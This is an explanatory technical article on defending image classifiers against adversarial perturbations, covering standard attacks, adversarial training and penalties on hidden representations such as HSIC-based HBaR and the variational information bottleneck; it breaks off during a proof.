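# Penalties on Hidden Representations and the Adversarial Robustness of Image Classifiers

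## Adversarial attacks, hidden layers and statistical dependence

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The best classifiers are neural networks, but someone who knows the network can make it return a wrong label by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep returning the right label for pictures altered this way. Most methods for improving it modify the training images. A smaller group adds a penalty to the training objective that affects the network's hidden representation, which is what it computes between the image and the label. The penalty makes this representation depend less on the image, more on the correct label, or both.

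### How a classifier turns an image into an answer

A network computes in layers. The first layer turns the pixel values into a new list of numbers, the next layer turns that list into another, and the last layer outputs one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. The list of numbers a middle layer produces is called a hidden representation. By convention, X is the image, Y the correct label and Z the hidden representation.

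A network can be split at any hidden layer into an encoder f, which maps the input X to a representation Z = f(X), and a function g, which turns Z into class scores. *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2021) splits the network this way to study HBaR, a penalty that acts on every hidden layer at once. The output layer receives only the last hidden layer's representation, Z_M, so an attacker must change Z_M to change the network's answer. This is why hidden layers look like a good place for a defence.

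The usual training loss is cross-entropy. The scores s_1, …, s_K become probabilities through p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j), and the loss on one image is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. A probability of 0.9 on the correct class gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Training goes through the images in small batches and, for each batch, shifts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. A penalty is an extra term added to this loss, multiplied by a penalty weight that sets how much it counts relative to the cross-entropy. Cross-entropy alone measures how well the network classifies the training images, but not how well it classifies images very close to them.

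### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For a given image x, they searched for the smallest change r that would make a network assign x + r a wrong label of their choice. They found such a change for every network and image they tried, and it was hard to see. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits nearly unreadable to people but still left accuracy at 51%. The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size.

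Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple account of why small changes to an image can fool a classifier. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by εmn. This increase grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. A small colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 the sum rises by about 96 times the average weight magnitude. Random noise raises the sum about as often as it lowers it, so its effects mostly cancel.

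To measure robustness, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start with an image that the network classifies correctly. They define an adversarial example as any valid image within a distance ε of the original that the network assigns to a different class. The most common distance is the l-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker can change every pixel by up to ε. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda, which the network labels "panda", and a copy that looks identical but gets a different label.

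Three datasets recur in this literature. MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, and CIFAR-100 of photographs of the same size in a hundred classes. The usual radius is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, about 0.03, on both CIFAR sets. The MNIST radius can be much larger because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and a person can still read a digit after a shift of 0.3. CIFAR photographs have fine shades, and a radius of 8/255 is eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale of ordinary image files.

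### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, perturbs an image in a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss, which turns the image x into x + ε · sign(∇L). With ε = 0.25, this made a network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test images.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same move with smaller steps. It usually starts from a random point within the allowed radius, recomputes the gradient after each step, and pulls any pixel that has left the radius back to its edge. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test, with 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and up to 20 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Papers often include the number of steps in the name, as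 in PGD-20. One of the paper's MNIST networks kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one random start, but 89.3% against 100 steps from twenty starts. In many result tables, a column headed CW stands for PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which directly compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the others.

A single PGD run can miss adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein traced this to two features of the attack. Its step size is fixed, and a poor choice leaves the search stuck. Its loss is cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks towards zero once the network puts almost all probability on one class, so that the attack has no direction to follow (one form of gradient obfuscation, where a model's gradients mislead the attack and the model looks more robust than it is). Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in a fixed configuration:

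- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm with a loss that does not change when someone rescales the class scores;
- FAB, a separate attack that also uses gradients;
- Square Attack, which ignores gradients and only queries the model, up to 5,000 times per image.

On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy below the published figure in all but two cases, and the gap exceeded 10 points for 13 models. It is still the usual test, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defences by it. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models and 38 CIFAR-100 models on that leaderboard at radius 8/255. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a defence paper, still reports FGSM, PGD and CW results alongside AutoAttack, so its numbers can be compared with older ones.

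### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave half the weight in the loss to clean images and half to FGSM versions of them, regenerated as the network changed. This cut the error on FGSM-attacked MNIST images from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large radii, a network trained on FGSM images overfits to that narrow kind of change and has no robustness against PGD.

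PGD training aims to find the parameters θ that minimise the average, over images and labels, of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ within the radius. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training on the resulting images handles the outer minimum. Two variants are common in later papers. TRADES adds a term that keeps the predictions on an image and its attacked copy close together, and MART gives extra weight to images that the network gets wrong even before the attack.

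Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. With a seven-step attack, each batch needs seven gradient computations for the attack and one more for the parameters. A penalty on hidden representations doesn't require attacked images, which is much of its appeal, but it can also be combined with adversarial training, as Wang and colleagues did.

### Two accuracies, and a model that ignores its input

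Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack within a stated radius. A stronger attack can only lower robust accuracy, so the figure from any one attack is an upper limit on the model's true robustness within that radius.

Training that raises a classifier's robust accuracy usually lowers its clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% against 20-step PGD. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training.

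A model that gives the same answer to every image is right 10% of the time when there are ten equally frequent classes. Its robust accuracy is also 10%, because no change to the image changes its answer. (The MNIST classes are not perfectly equal, so a model that always answers "1" scores 11.35% on the test set.) With a hundred equally frequent classes, both accuracies are 1%. Such a model is useless, but its robust accuracy is higher than that of many ordinary networks, whose accuracy falls to zero under a good attack. A robust accuracy near 10% therefore means little without the clean accuracy.

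Training can produce such models by accident. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting one fixed class, although they learned the task well from clean images. When the radius is too large, no classifier can do better than a constant one. According to the same paper, an attacker who may shift each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey, so the classifier can only guess. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) treats an accuracy above 10% at a radius of 0.5 as a sign that the attack failed.

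### Dependence and mutual information

A penalty that makes Z depend less on X needs a measure of dependence. Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. Correlation is too weak a measure because it detects only linear relationships. If X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Z = X², their correlation is zero, although X determines Z.

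Mutual information catches dependence of every form. For a representation and a label it is

I(Z,Y) = ∫ p(z,y) log [ p(z,y) / (p(z) p(y)) ] dz dy,

the average logarithm of how much more often a pair of values occurs together than it would if the two were independent. It is zero exactly when they are independent. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. For ten equally frequent digits, a Z that settles the digit has log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 bits of information about the label, a Z that settles only whether the digit is odd or even has 1 bit, and a constant Z has none. The same arithmetic sets a floor for I(X,Z). As Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, observe, a representation with fewer than 3.32 bits about the image cannot keep ten classes apart.

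Mutual information is hard to compute because the formula requires the probability of each image, and of each combination of image and representation, and these are unknown. Counting examples is not enough to estimate them. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even with only black and white allowed there are 2^784 possible images, a number with 237 digits, while the training set has 60,000. Alemi and colleagues name two situations where exact computation is practical, when all the variables are discrete (as with words) and when they are jointly Gaussian. Photographs and network layers satisfy neither condition. Designers of penalties must therefore replace mutual information with something they can compute, either a bound on it or a different measure of dependence such as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which uses only similarities between the examples in a batch.

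### The information bottleneck

The idea behind most of these penalties is older than deep learning. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 1999 as a definition of a good summary: keep what predicts the target and discard the rest. In the notation of Alemi and colleagues the objective is to maximise

I(Z,Y) − β I(Z,X),

where β ≥ 0 sets the price of each bit about the image. The first part rewards dependence on the label and the second charges for dependence on the input.

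At β = 0 the objective does not penalise information about the image, so a plain copy, Z = X, is already optimal. Because Z comes from X alone, it cannot hold more information about the label than about the image, so I(Z,Y) ≤ I(Z,X) and the objective is at most (1 − β) I(Z,X). If β is above 1, this bound is never positive, and a constant Z is optimal because it scores zero. If β is between 0 and 1 and the image determines the label, the best Z holds only the label. As β increases, the optimal Z therefore goes from a copy of the image, to its class alone, to a constant, which gives the constant classifier again. Real networks optimise approximations of this objective, and the weight at which one of them collapses can only be found by experiment.

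The link to robustness is an intuition. An adversarial change is a detail of the image unrelated to its class, so if Z discards such details, the attacker has fewer ways to change the prediction. Alemi and colleagues, whose encoder maps each image to a distribution over Z values instead of a single point, express the same intuition by saying that small, idiosyncratic perturbations have difficulty getting through the bottleneck.

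Limiting the mutual information between the image and Z does not guarantee robustness, because mutual information is an average over ordinary images, while an attacker looks for the worst image within a radius. For example, if Z is just the predicted class of an easily fooled ten-class network, it holds at most 3.32 bits about the image, which is about as tight a bottleneck as the task permits, yet every attack that fooled the network still works. Korshunova and colleagues also note that the bottleneck loss does not penalise mistakes on perturbed images, so the model's decision boundaries can lie anywhere, including very close to the data. Compression may still favour robust solutions in practice.

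Three empirical questions remain. The most basic is whether penalties of this kind make classifiers any harder to fool with attacks strong enough to test their robustness.

The penalty has two parts. The input term lowers the dependence between the input X and the hidden representation Z, and the label term raises the dependence between the label Y and Z. The label term might be redundant, because cross-entropy already rewards a network for keeping label information, or it might be the only thing that stops a strong input term from removing all information from Z.

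The last question is how robustness changes with the penalty weights, λx for the input term and λy for the label term. At zero weight the penalty has no effect, and at a very large λx the model may perform no better than a constant classifier. Any benefit must come from weights between these extremes, and a designer needs to know how wide the useful range is.

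## How the penalties are defined and computed

The input term and the label term both need a measure of dependence that a program can compute. Some designers use HSIC, while others add random noise to the representation and use bounds on mutual information.

### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

HSIC starts from a kernel, a function k(a, b) that returns the similarity of two items. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 when a and b are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how far apart two items must be before they count as different. For labels, a simpler kernel that returns 1 if two labels are the same and 0 if they differ is enough.

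Let (X, Z) and (X′, Z′) be two independent draws of an image and its representation. With a kernel k_X for images and a kernel k_Z for representations, the definition is

HSIC(X,Z) = E[k_X(X,X′) k_Z(Z,Z′)] + E[k_X(X,X′)] E[k_Z(Z,Z′)] − 2 E[ E_X′[k_X(X,X′)] E_Z′[k_Z(Z,Z′)] ].

The first expectation is large when images that look alike also have similar representations. The other two correct for how similar images and representations are on average. If X and Z are independent, all three expectations equal E[k_X] E[k_Z] and cancel, so HSIC is zero. With Gaussian kernels, HSIC is zero only if X and Z are independent, as Ma, Lewis and Kleijn (2019) point out in *The HSIC Bottleneck*.

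A kernel implicitly maps each item to a vector, possibly with infinitely many coordinates, and the similarity of two items is the inner product of their vectors. The cross-covariance operator is the counterpart of a covariance matrix between the image vectors and the representation vectors. HSIC is named after the Hilbert-Schmidt norm of this operator and equals the square of that norm, which is the sum of the operator's squared entries.

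In practice, a program estimates HSIC from a batch of n images. It fills an n × n matrix K_X with the similarities between every pair of images, and a second matrix K_Z with the similarities between their representations. The estimate is

tr(K_X H K_Z H) / (n − 1)²,

where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying a kernel matrix by H on both sides subtracts the mean of each row and column. The trace then multiplies the two centred matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. The result works like a covariance between two lists of pairwise similarities.

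Unlike mutual information, HSIC can be estimated without knowing the probability of any image. Ma and colleagues add that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, regardless of the number of pixels. The drawback is that HSIC has no unit, so a value of 0.2 does not correspond to any number of bits, and the value changes with the kernel.

### A worked example with four images

In a batch of two cats and two trucks, K_Y has a 1 for each pair of images from the same class and a 0 for each pair from different classes. If the image kernel treats all four images as completely different, K_X is the identity matrix. A representation that is the same for every image has a kernel matrix K_Z of all ones. One that holds only the class has a K_Z equal to K_Y, and one that keeps all four images distinct has a K_Z equal to the identity.

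For the class-only representation, tr(K_X H K_Z H) is the sum of the diagonal of K_Z minus a quarter of the sum of all its entries, or 4 − 8/4 = 2. Dividing by (4 − 1)² = 9 gives 0.222. For the label, centring K_Y turns its ones into ½ and its zeros into −½. Multiplying the result by K_Z entry by entry leaves eight entries of ½. Their sum is 4, and dividing by 9 gives 0.444. The other rows are computed the same way, and the last two columns show the mutual information for comparison.

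| Representation | HSIC with the image | HSIC with the label | Bits about the image | Bits about the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class only | 0.222 | 0.444 | 1 | 1 |
| All four distinct | 0.333 | 0.222 | 2 | 1 |

The input term alone is lowest for the constant representation. With both terms, the penalty is λx HSIC(X,Z) − λy HSIC(Y,Z). It is 0 for the constant representation and 0.222λx − 0.444λy for the class-only one, so the class-only representation is better whenever λy exceeds λx/2. Keeping all four images distinct is never the best option, because it gives a higher HSIC(X,Z) and a lower HSIC(Y,Z) than the class-only representation.

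This comparison leaves out cross-entropy, which also favours keeping the class. With two equally frequent classes, the lowest cross-entropy a constant representation can reach is 0.69, from predicting 0.5 for each class. A class-only representation can bring it close to zero. Even with λy = 0, the class-only representation therefore has the lower total loss if 0.222λx is below 0.69, or λx is below about 3.1. In that range, cross-entropy alone can in principle prevent a collapse. However, this calculation compares only the final losses, and training may still get stuck at the constant representation.

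The table also shows that the label term rewards Z for placing images of the same class together, as well as for keeping the classes apart. The class-only and all-distinct representations both determine the class, so both have 1 bit of information about it, but HSIC is twice as high for the class-only one.

### HBaR

HBaR adds both HSIC terms to the ordinary classification loss. For a network with M layers whose outputs are Z_1, …, Z_M, Wang and colleagues minimise

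L(θ) + λx Σ_j HSIC(X, Z_j) − λy Σ_j HSIC(Y, Z_j),

where L is the cross-entropy and each sum runs over all M layers. The penalty acts on every layer, but the HSIC values that they report are for Z_M only. A low reported value therefore does not show that the earlier layers also depend little on the image.

Training repeats the same steps for each batch:

1. Run the images through the network and keep the output of every layer.
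2. Compute K_X from the images, K_Y from the labels and one kernel matrix for each layer.
3. Compute the cross-entropy and the two HSIC values for each layer, and combine them into the loss.
4. Backpropagate the loss through the whole network and update the parameters.

K_X and K_Y depend only on the data, so the penalty influences the network through the layers' kernel matrices. Cross-entropy is computed separately for each image, but HSIC depends on how the images in a batch relate to one another, so the batch size is part of the method. Wang and colleagues use batches of 256 images on MNIST and 128 on the CIFAR datasets.

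They use Gaussian kernels for the images and the layers, and a linear kernel, which is an inner product, for the labels. Each label is a list with a 1 in the position of its class and zeros elsewhere, so the inner product of two labels is 1 if the images are in the same class and 0 otherwise, as in the four-image example.

The width of each Gaussian kernel is σ = 5√d, where d is the number of values in the item. Ma and colleagues introduced this scaling because squared distances between random points grow with the number of dimensions. With it, the same multiplier of 5 can be used for layers of different sizes. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, σ is 140.

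The choice of width still matters. Ma and colleagues trained three networks with base widths of 1, 5 and 10, instead of one with a base width of 5, and averaged their representations. The combination did better than any single width, and they concluded that a single width misses some of the dependence.

The number of operations in the plain estimator grows with the square of the batch size, n. Each layer needs n² similarities, and each similarity takes about d operations, so M layers take on the order of Mn²d operations. With 128 images, a kernel matrix has 16,384 entries. Wang and colleagues describe the extra time as small compared with ordinary training, because a graphics processor can compute the entries in parallel.

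Wang and colleagues combine HBaR with adversarial training by replacing L with the loss on attacked images. The HSIC terms still use the clean images, so the combined method never directly penalises the dependence between an attacked image and its representation.

### The version of HSIC behind the reported values

Wang and colleagues give the plain estimator, but it cannot produce the values they report, which are as high as 56.38 for HSIC(X, Z_M). Their kernels have values between 0 and 1, with 1s on the diagonal, so the trace of a centred n × n kernel matrix is at most n − 1. The trace of a product of two such matrices is at most the product of their traces, so the plain estimate cannot exceed (n − 1)²/(n − 1)² = 1.

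The kernel width makes the mismatch larger. If σ is 5√d and pixel values run from 0 to 1, even an all-black and an all-white image have a similarity of exp(−1/50), or about 0.98. Every entry of K_X is then at least that large, and the plain HSIC with the image cannot exceed about 0.02. The identity matrix in the four-image example corresponds to a much narrower kernel.

The likely explanation is a normalised version of HSIC, which Ma and colleagues use in their experiments. It is tr(K̃_X K̃_Z), with

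K̃ = K̄ (K̄ + εnI)⁻¹,

where K̄ is a centred kernel matrix and ε is a small constant. The formula replaces each eigenvalue v of K̄ with v/(v + εn). Eigenvalues much larger than εn become almost 1, and those much smaller become almost 0. The normalised value roughly counts the directions of variation that the two matrices share, however strong each one is.

Three pieces of evidence support this reading. Wang and colleagues built their code on the framework of Ma and colleagues. *H-SPLID* (Miklautz, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the HBaR paper, uses the normalised operator and cites HBaR among the earlier work it follows in doing so. With ten classes, the centred label matrix has nine non-zero eigenvalues, so the normalised HSIC with the label cannot exceed 9, and the highest value Wang and colleagues report is 9.00. The evidence is indirect because the README of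 the public code, *HBaR*, from Northeastern University's SPIRAL group, covers set-up and training scripts but does not specify the version.

The two versions of the penalty respond differently to rescaling. Under the plain estimator, a network can lower HSIC(X,Z) by multiplying every value in Z by a small number. A kernel of fixed width then gives nearly the same value for every pair of representations, but the network has lost no information, because the next layer can scale the values up again. Under the normalised version, this rescaling has almost no effect until the eigenvalues become comparable to εn. Miklautz and colleagues chose the normalised version for this insensitivity to scale.

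In the four-image example, with ε close to zero, the normalised values for the image and the label are 0 and 0 for the constant representation, 1 and 1 for the class-only one, and 3 and 1 when all four images stay distinct. These values follow the same order as the mutual information in the table. The label term is now the same for the class-only and all-distinct representations, so only the input term penalises keeping differences within a class. The class-only representation now has a lower penalty than the constant one when λy exceeds λx, rather than when it exceeds λx/2.

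The same threshold applies to ten equally frequent classes, where both terms equal 9 for a class-only representation. Without adversarial training, Wang and colleagues chose weights at which the penalty clearly favours keeping the label information, with λx = 1 and λy = 50 on MNIST, and λx = 0.006 and λy = 0.05 on CIFAR-10. When they combined HBaR with PGD training on MNIST, they used λx = 0.003 and λy = 0.001. At those weights the penalty alone would favour a constant representation, but only by 9 × 0.002 = 0.018 per layer. A constant classifier has a cross-entropy of 2.30, so in that setting it is mainly the cross-entropy that preserves the label information.

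### Other penalties built on HSIC

HBaR adapts a method that Ma and colleagues designed to train networks without backpropagation. For each layer, they minimise HSIC(X, Z_j) − β HSIC(Y, Z_j), using normalised HSIC, and update only that layer's parameters. They set β to 500, which corresponds to a λy 500 times as large as λx.

These layers are trained without cross-entropy, so the HSIC label term is their only source of label information, and with β = 0 a constant representation would be optimal. To get a classification, either the last layer is given one unit per class and each unit is matched afterwards to the class it responds to, or the network is frozen and one additional layer is trained on top with cross-entropy. In HBaR, by contrast, every layer gets label information from both backpropagated cross-entropy and the label term.

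Greenfeld and Shalit (2020) apply HSIC to the network's errors instead of to a hidden layer. Wang and colleagues describe the penalty as HSIC(X, Y − h(X)), where h(X) is the network's prediction and Y − h(X) is the residual. It is meant to keep a model accurate when the distribution of images changes between training and use.

This penalty treats a constant classifier very differently from HBaR's input term. A perfect classifier has a residual of zero for every image, so its penalty is zero. A constant classifier's residual changes with the class, which depends on the image. In the four-image example, the plain HSIC of a constant classifier is 0.222 if the kernel treats the residuals of cats and trucks as completely different. The dependence measure already includes the label, so a separate label term is unnecessary. But a perfect classifier incurs no penalty however much its hidden layers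 depend on the image, so the penalty does not directly compress anything.

The loss in *IB-RAR* (Xu, Perin and Picek, 2023) has the same form as HBaR's, using HSIC as a substitute for mutual information, but it penalises only some layers. To choose them, Xu and colleagues train a separate network for each hidden layer, penalising only that layer. They keep the layers whose networks are clearly more accurate under a PGD attack than a network trained with cross-entropy only. For VGG16, a convolutional network with 16 layers, these are the last block of convolutional layers and the first two fully connected layers. A weakness of this test is that a layer that merely obstructs the attack's gradients would also pass.

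The second part of IB-RAR is a feature mask. Each channel of a convolutional layer is a grid of numbers produced by one filter. Xu and colleagues compute how strongly each channel of the last convolutional layer depends on the label, and set the 5% of channels with the lowest values to zero. The mask relies on the penalty, which they expect to make the network separate useful channels from useless ones more clearly.

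Like Wang and colleagues, they use clean images for the HSIC terms during adversarial training. When they also tried attacked images, accuracy under PGD rose or stayed about the same, but accuracy under other attacks fell.

### The variational information bottleneck

An ordinary network computes Z from the image without randomness. Ma and colleagues note that if the image is a continuous variable, the mutual information between the image and Z is then infinite, however much the network appears to compress the image. A penalty based on mutual information therefore requires noise in the representation.

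The variational information bottleneck (VIB), introduced by Alemi and colleagues, adds noise at one layer. For each image x, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every coordinate of Z. The network then draws z = μ + s·e, where e is random noise from a standard Gaussian. Because e does not depend on the parameters, backpropagation can pass through this step to μ and s. A second network, the decoder, turns z into a probability q(y|z) for each class. In the main MNIST model in that work, Z has 256 coordinates and the decoder is a single linear layer followed by a softmax.

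The exact mutual information is still out of reach, because it involves the distribution of Z over all images. Alemi and colleagues replace the two unknown distributions with approximations, which gives two bounds:

I(Z,Y) ≥ E[log q(y|z)] + H(Y),

I(Z,X) ≤ E[ KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ].

H(Y) is the entropy of the labels, which training cannot change. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. The distribution p(z|x) is the encoder's noisy output for one image, and r(z) is a fixed reference, here a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. Both bounds follow from the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Together they give the loss to minimise,

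E[−log q(y|z)] + β E[ KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ].

When the noise in each coordinate is independent, the KL term is a sum over coordinates, each contributing ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²). If μ = 0 and s = 1 for every image, the coordinate is pure noise and adds nothing to the penalty. If an image has μ = 2 and s = 0.1, the coordinate adds about 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits. Once s is small, halving it again adds almost exactly one more bit. The KL term therefore penalizes precision, and a higher β strengthens the penalty. Alemi and colleagues observe that if β is zero, s shrinks towards 0 during training and the network becomes almost deterministic.

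In VIB the label enters only through the first part of the loss, the ordinary cross-entropy averaged over the noise. The first bound shows that lowering this cross-entropy raises a lower bound on I(Z,Y), so it already serves as the label term, and the KL penalty concerns only the input. By this standard HBaR counts the label twice, once in the cross-entropy and once in the HSIC label term. The HSIC label term may still help, because it acts directly on each layer and because lowering a layer's HSIC with the image is not the same as lowering the number of bits the layer carries about the image.

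At test time, the network can either average its predictions over several random draws of z or use only the mean μ. Alemi and colleagues average over 12 draws. Korshunova and colleagues evaluate both options on MNIST and get different results, so reports of VIB's robustness need to specify which option was used.

### The conditional entropy bottleneck and class clusters

VIB charges for information about the class as well as for irrelevant detail. With ten equally frequent classes, even a perfect class-only representation has 3.32 bits about the image, and the KL penalty is at least that large. The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) removes this charge. It replaces the single reference r(z) with a separate reference q(z|y) for each class, and Korshunova and colleagues give its loss as

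E[−log q(y|z)] + e^(−ρ) E[ log( p(z|x) / q(z|y) ) ].

The second expectation is an upper bound on I(Z,X) − I(Z,Y), the information Z contains about the image beyond its class. A representation that encodes only the class can bring this to zero. The penalty weight is e^(−ρ), so a smaller ρ means stronger compression. The weight is 0.37 at ρ = 1, 0.14 at ρ = 2 and 0.05 at ρ = 3.

CEB uses the label twice, in the cross-entropy and in the choice of reference distribution. The reference for class y is a Gaussian centred on a learned point μ_y. Both the encoder and the references have a fixed standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, whereas a VIB encoder learns its standard deviations.

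With these fixed deviations, the KL divergence between an image's distribution and its class reference simplifies to ½‖μ(x) − μ_y‖², half the squared distance between the image's mean and its class centre. CEB therefore pulls the images of each class into a cluster. Moving the clusters further apart does not increase the penalty, and it lowers the cross-entropy because the noise then causes fewer mistakes. Under VIB, moving a mean away from the origin always increases the penalty. But CEB's penalty does not prevent a collapse by itself. If all the class centres coincide, giving every image that same mean also makes the penalty zero, and only the cross-entropy raises the loss.

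Other penalties shape class clusters without measuring information. A simple one sums the squared distances between each image's Z and the mean Z of its class. It needs neither noise nor a kernel, and the computation it requires grows only in proportion to the batch size. Mustafa and colleagues (2019) and Pang and colleagues (2020) proposed defences that shape class clusters in the last hidden layer.

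Such a penalty has no explicit input term, but it has a similar effect on the training images because tight clusters leave little room for differences between images of the same class. Like the bottleneck losses, it does not cover altered copies of those images.

### H-SPLID

Miklautz and colleagues combine clusters with HSIC. Their method, H-SPLID, splits the coordinates of the last hidden layer into a salient part Z_s, which should hold what the task requires, and a remainder Z_n. The output layer uses only the salient part. A mask with one entry per coordinate defines the split, and the network learns the mask during training. The loss has five parts, each with its own weight:

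- cross-entropy, computed from Z_s;
- the squared distances between each Z_s and the mean of its class;
- the squared distances between each Z_n and the mean of all images;
- HSIC(X, Z_s), which lowers the salient part's dependence on the image;
- HSIC(Y, Z_n), which lowers the remainder's dependence on the label.

H-SPLID's label term has the opposite sign from HBaR's. HBaR raises the dependence between the label and every layer, whereas H-SPLID lowers the dependence between the label and the coordinates that the output layer ignores, to leave useful label information only in the salient part. As in CEB, a constant representation makes every part of the loss zero except cross-entropy, so only cross-entropy directly protects against collapse.

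Training alternates between the network and the mask. For one epoch, meaning one pass through the training data, the mask stays fixed and the network trains as usual. Then the network stays fixed, and a formula gives each mask entry,

b_i = λn T_i / (λs W_i + λn T_i).

Here T_i is the total squared deviation of coordinate i from its overall mean, W_i is its squared deviation from the class means, and λs and λn are the weights of the two distance penalties. A moving average smooths the changes between epochs. At the end, coordinates with a value above 0.5 count as salient.

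A coordinate passes the 0.5 threshold when W_i/T_i is below λn/λs. If λs is twice λn, for example, a coordinate passes when less than half of its variation is within classes. W_i can never exceed T_i, so with equal weights no coordinate would fall below the threshold. Splitting the coordinates therefore requires λs to be larger than λn.

The split also depends on the training images. If every bear in the data stands in front of a forest, the forest predicts the label as well as the bear does, and H-SPLID can classify the forest's features as salient. Miklautz and colleagues acknowledge that H-SPLID cannot separate a feature from a context that always accompanies it, and that doing so would require knowledge from outside the data.

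## Proofs that link dependence on the input to sensitivity

The input term penalizes statistical dependence on the input, but an attacker exploits how sharply the output changes around a single image. Wang and colleagues give two theorems connecting the two. Both assume a network that outputs a single number, h(x) = g(f(x)), as in a two-class task, and apply to any hidden layer Z = f(X).

### A bound on the variance of the output

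A kernel's function space contains every function that takes the inner product of an item's kernel vector with a fixed vector w. The length of w is the function's norm, and a function that changes quickly between similar items must have a long w.

The proofs start from a covariance inequality that Greenfeld and Shalit (2019), in *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, credit to Gretton and colleagues (2005):

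HSIC(X,Z) ≥ sup Cov[s(X), t(Z)],

where s and t range over the function spaces of the two kernels. If HSIC is small, no s(X) can vary much in step with any t(Z).

Wang and colleagues choose s = h and t = g. Since g(Z) and h(X) are the same number, their covariance is simply the variance of the output. After some rescaling, the appendix proof arrives at Theorem 1:

Var(h(X)) ≤ [M_X M_Z / (M_F M_G)] · HSIC(X,Z).

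M_X and M_Z are upper limits on the absolute values of h and g, and M_F and M_G are the same limits for functions in the two kernel spaces. (The main text prints different constants, which look like a misprint.)

If the labels −1 and +1 are equally frequent and the network always outputs the right one, its outputs have mean 0 and variance 1, so by Theorem 1 HSIC(X,Z) is at least M_F M_G / (M_X M_Z). Errors lower this bound slowly. A classifier that outputs −1 or +1 has a variance of at least 0.96 at 90% accuracy and at least 0.75 at 75% accuracy. Scaling the outputs down doesn't lower the bound if M_X and M_Z are the network's own limits, because both shrink by the same factor as the outputs.

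If the theorem holds, a network whose input term goes to zero ends up with a constant output. Wang and colleagues use this to motivate the label term. But cross-entropy also keeps the outputs of the two classes apart, so the theorem does not show that the label term has to use HSIC.

The variance also cannot distinguish a robust classifier from a fragile one, because any classifier that outputs −1 and +1 equally often has variance 1. Robustness depends on how much the output differs between an image and slightly altered copies of it, which the variance across images does not measure.

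### From variance to attacked images

Theorem 2 deals with attacks directly. It assumes that the pixels are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and standard deviation σ (here σ describes the pixels, not a kernel width). The attacker adds a change δ that moves no pixel by more than r. For an image with d pixel values, the proof runs as follows:

1. Apply the covariance inequality to one pixel X_i and the output. A Gaussian pixel has no largest value, so the proof first clips it to the range from −R to R. The covariance of the clipped pixel with the output is at most R M_Z HSIC(X,Z) / (M_F M_G). Clipping lowers the covariance by at most 2M_X σ exp(−R²/2σ²) / √(2π).
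2. Use Stein's identity, which holds for Gaussian variables: Cov[X_i, h(X)] = σ² E[∂h/∂x_i]. A limit on the covariance thus becomes a limit on the average slope of the output in the direction of that pixel.
3. Repeat the argument with −h in place of h, conclude that the same limit holds for the average absolute slope, E|∂h/∂x_i|, and add up the limits for all d pixels.
4. Use a Taylor expansion. For a small radius, |h(x+δ) − h(x)| is at most r times the sum of the absolute slopes, plus a remainder o(r) that shrinks faster than r.

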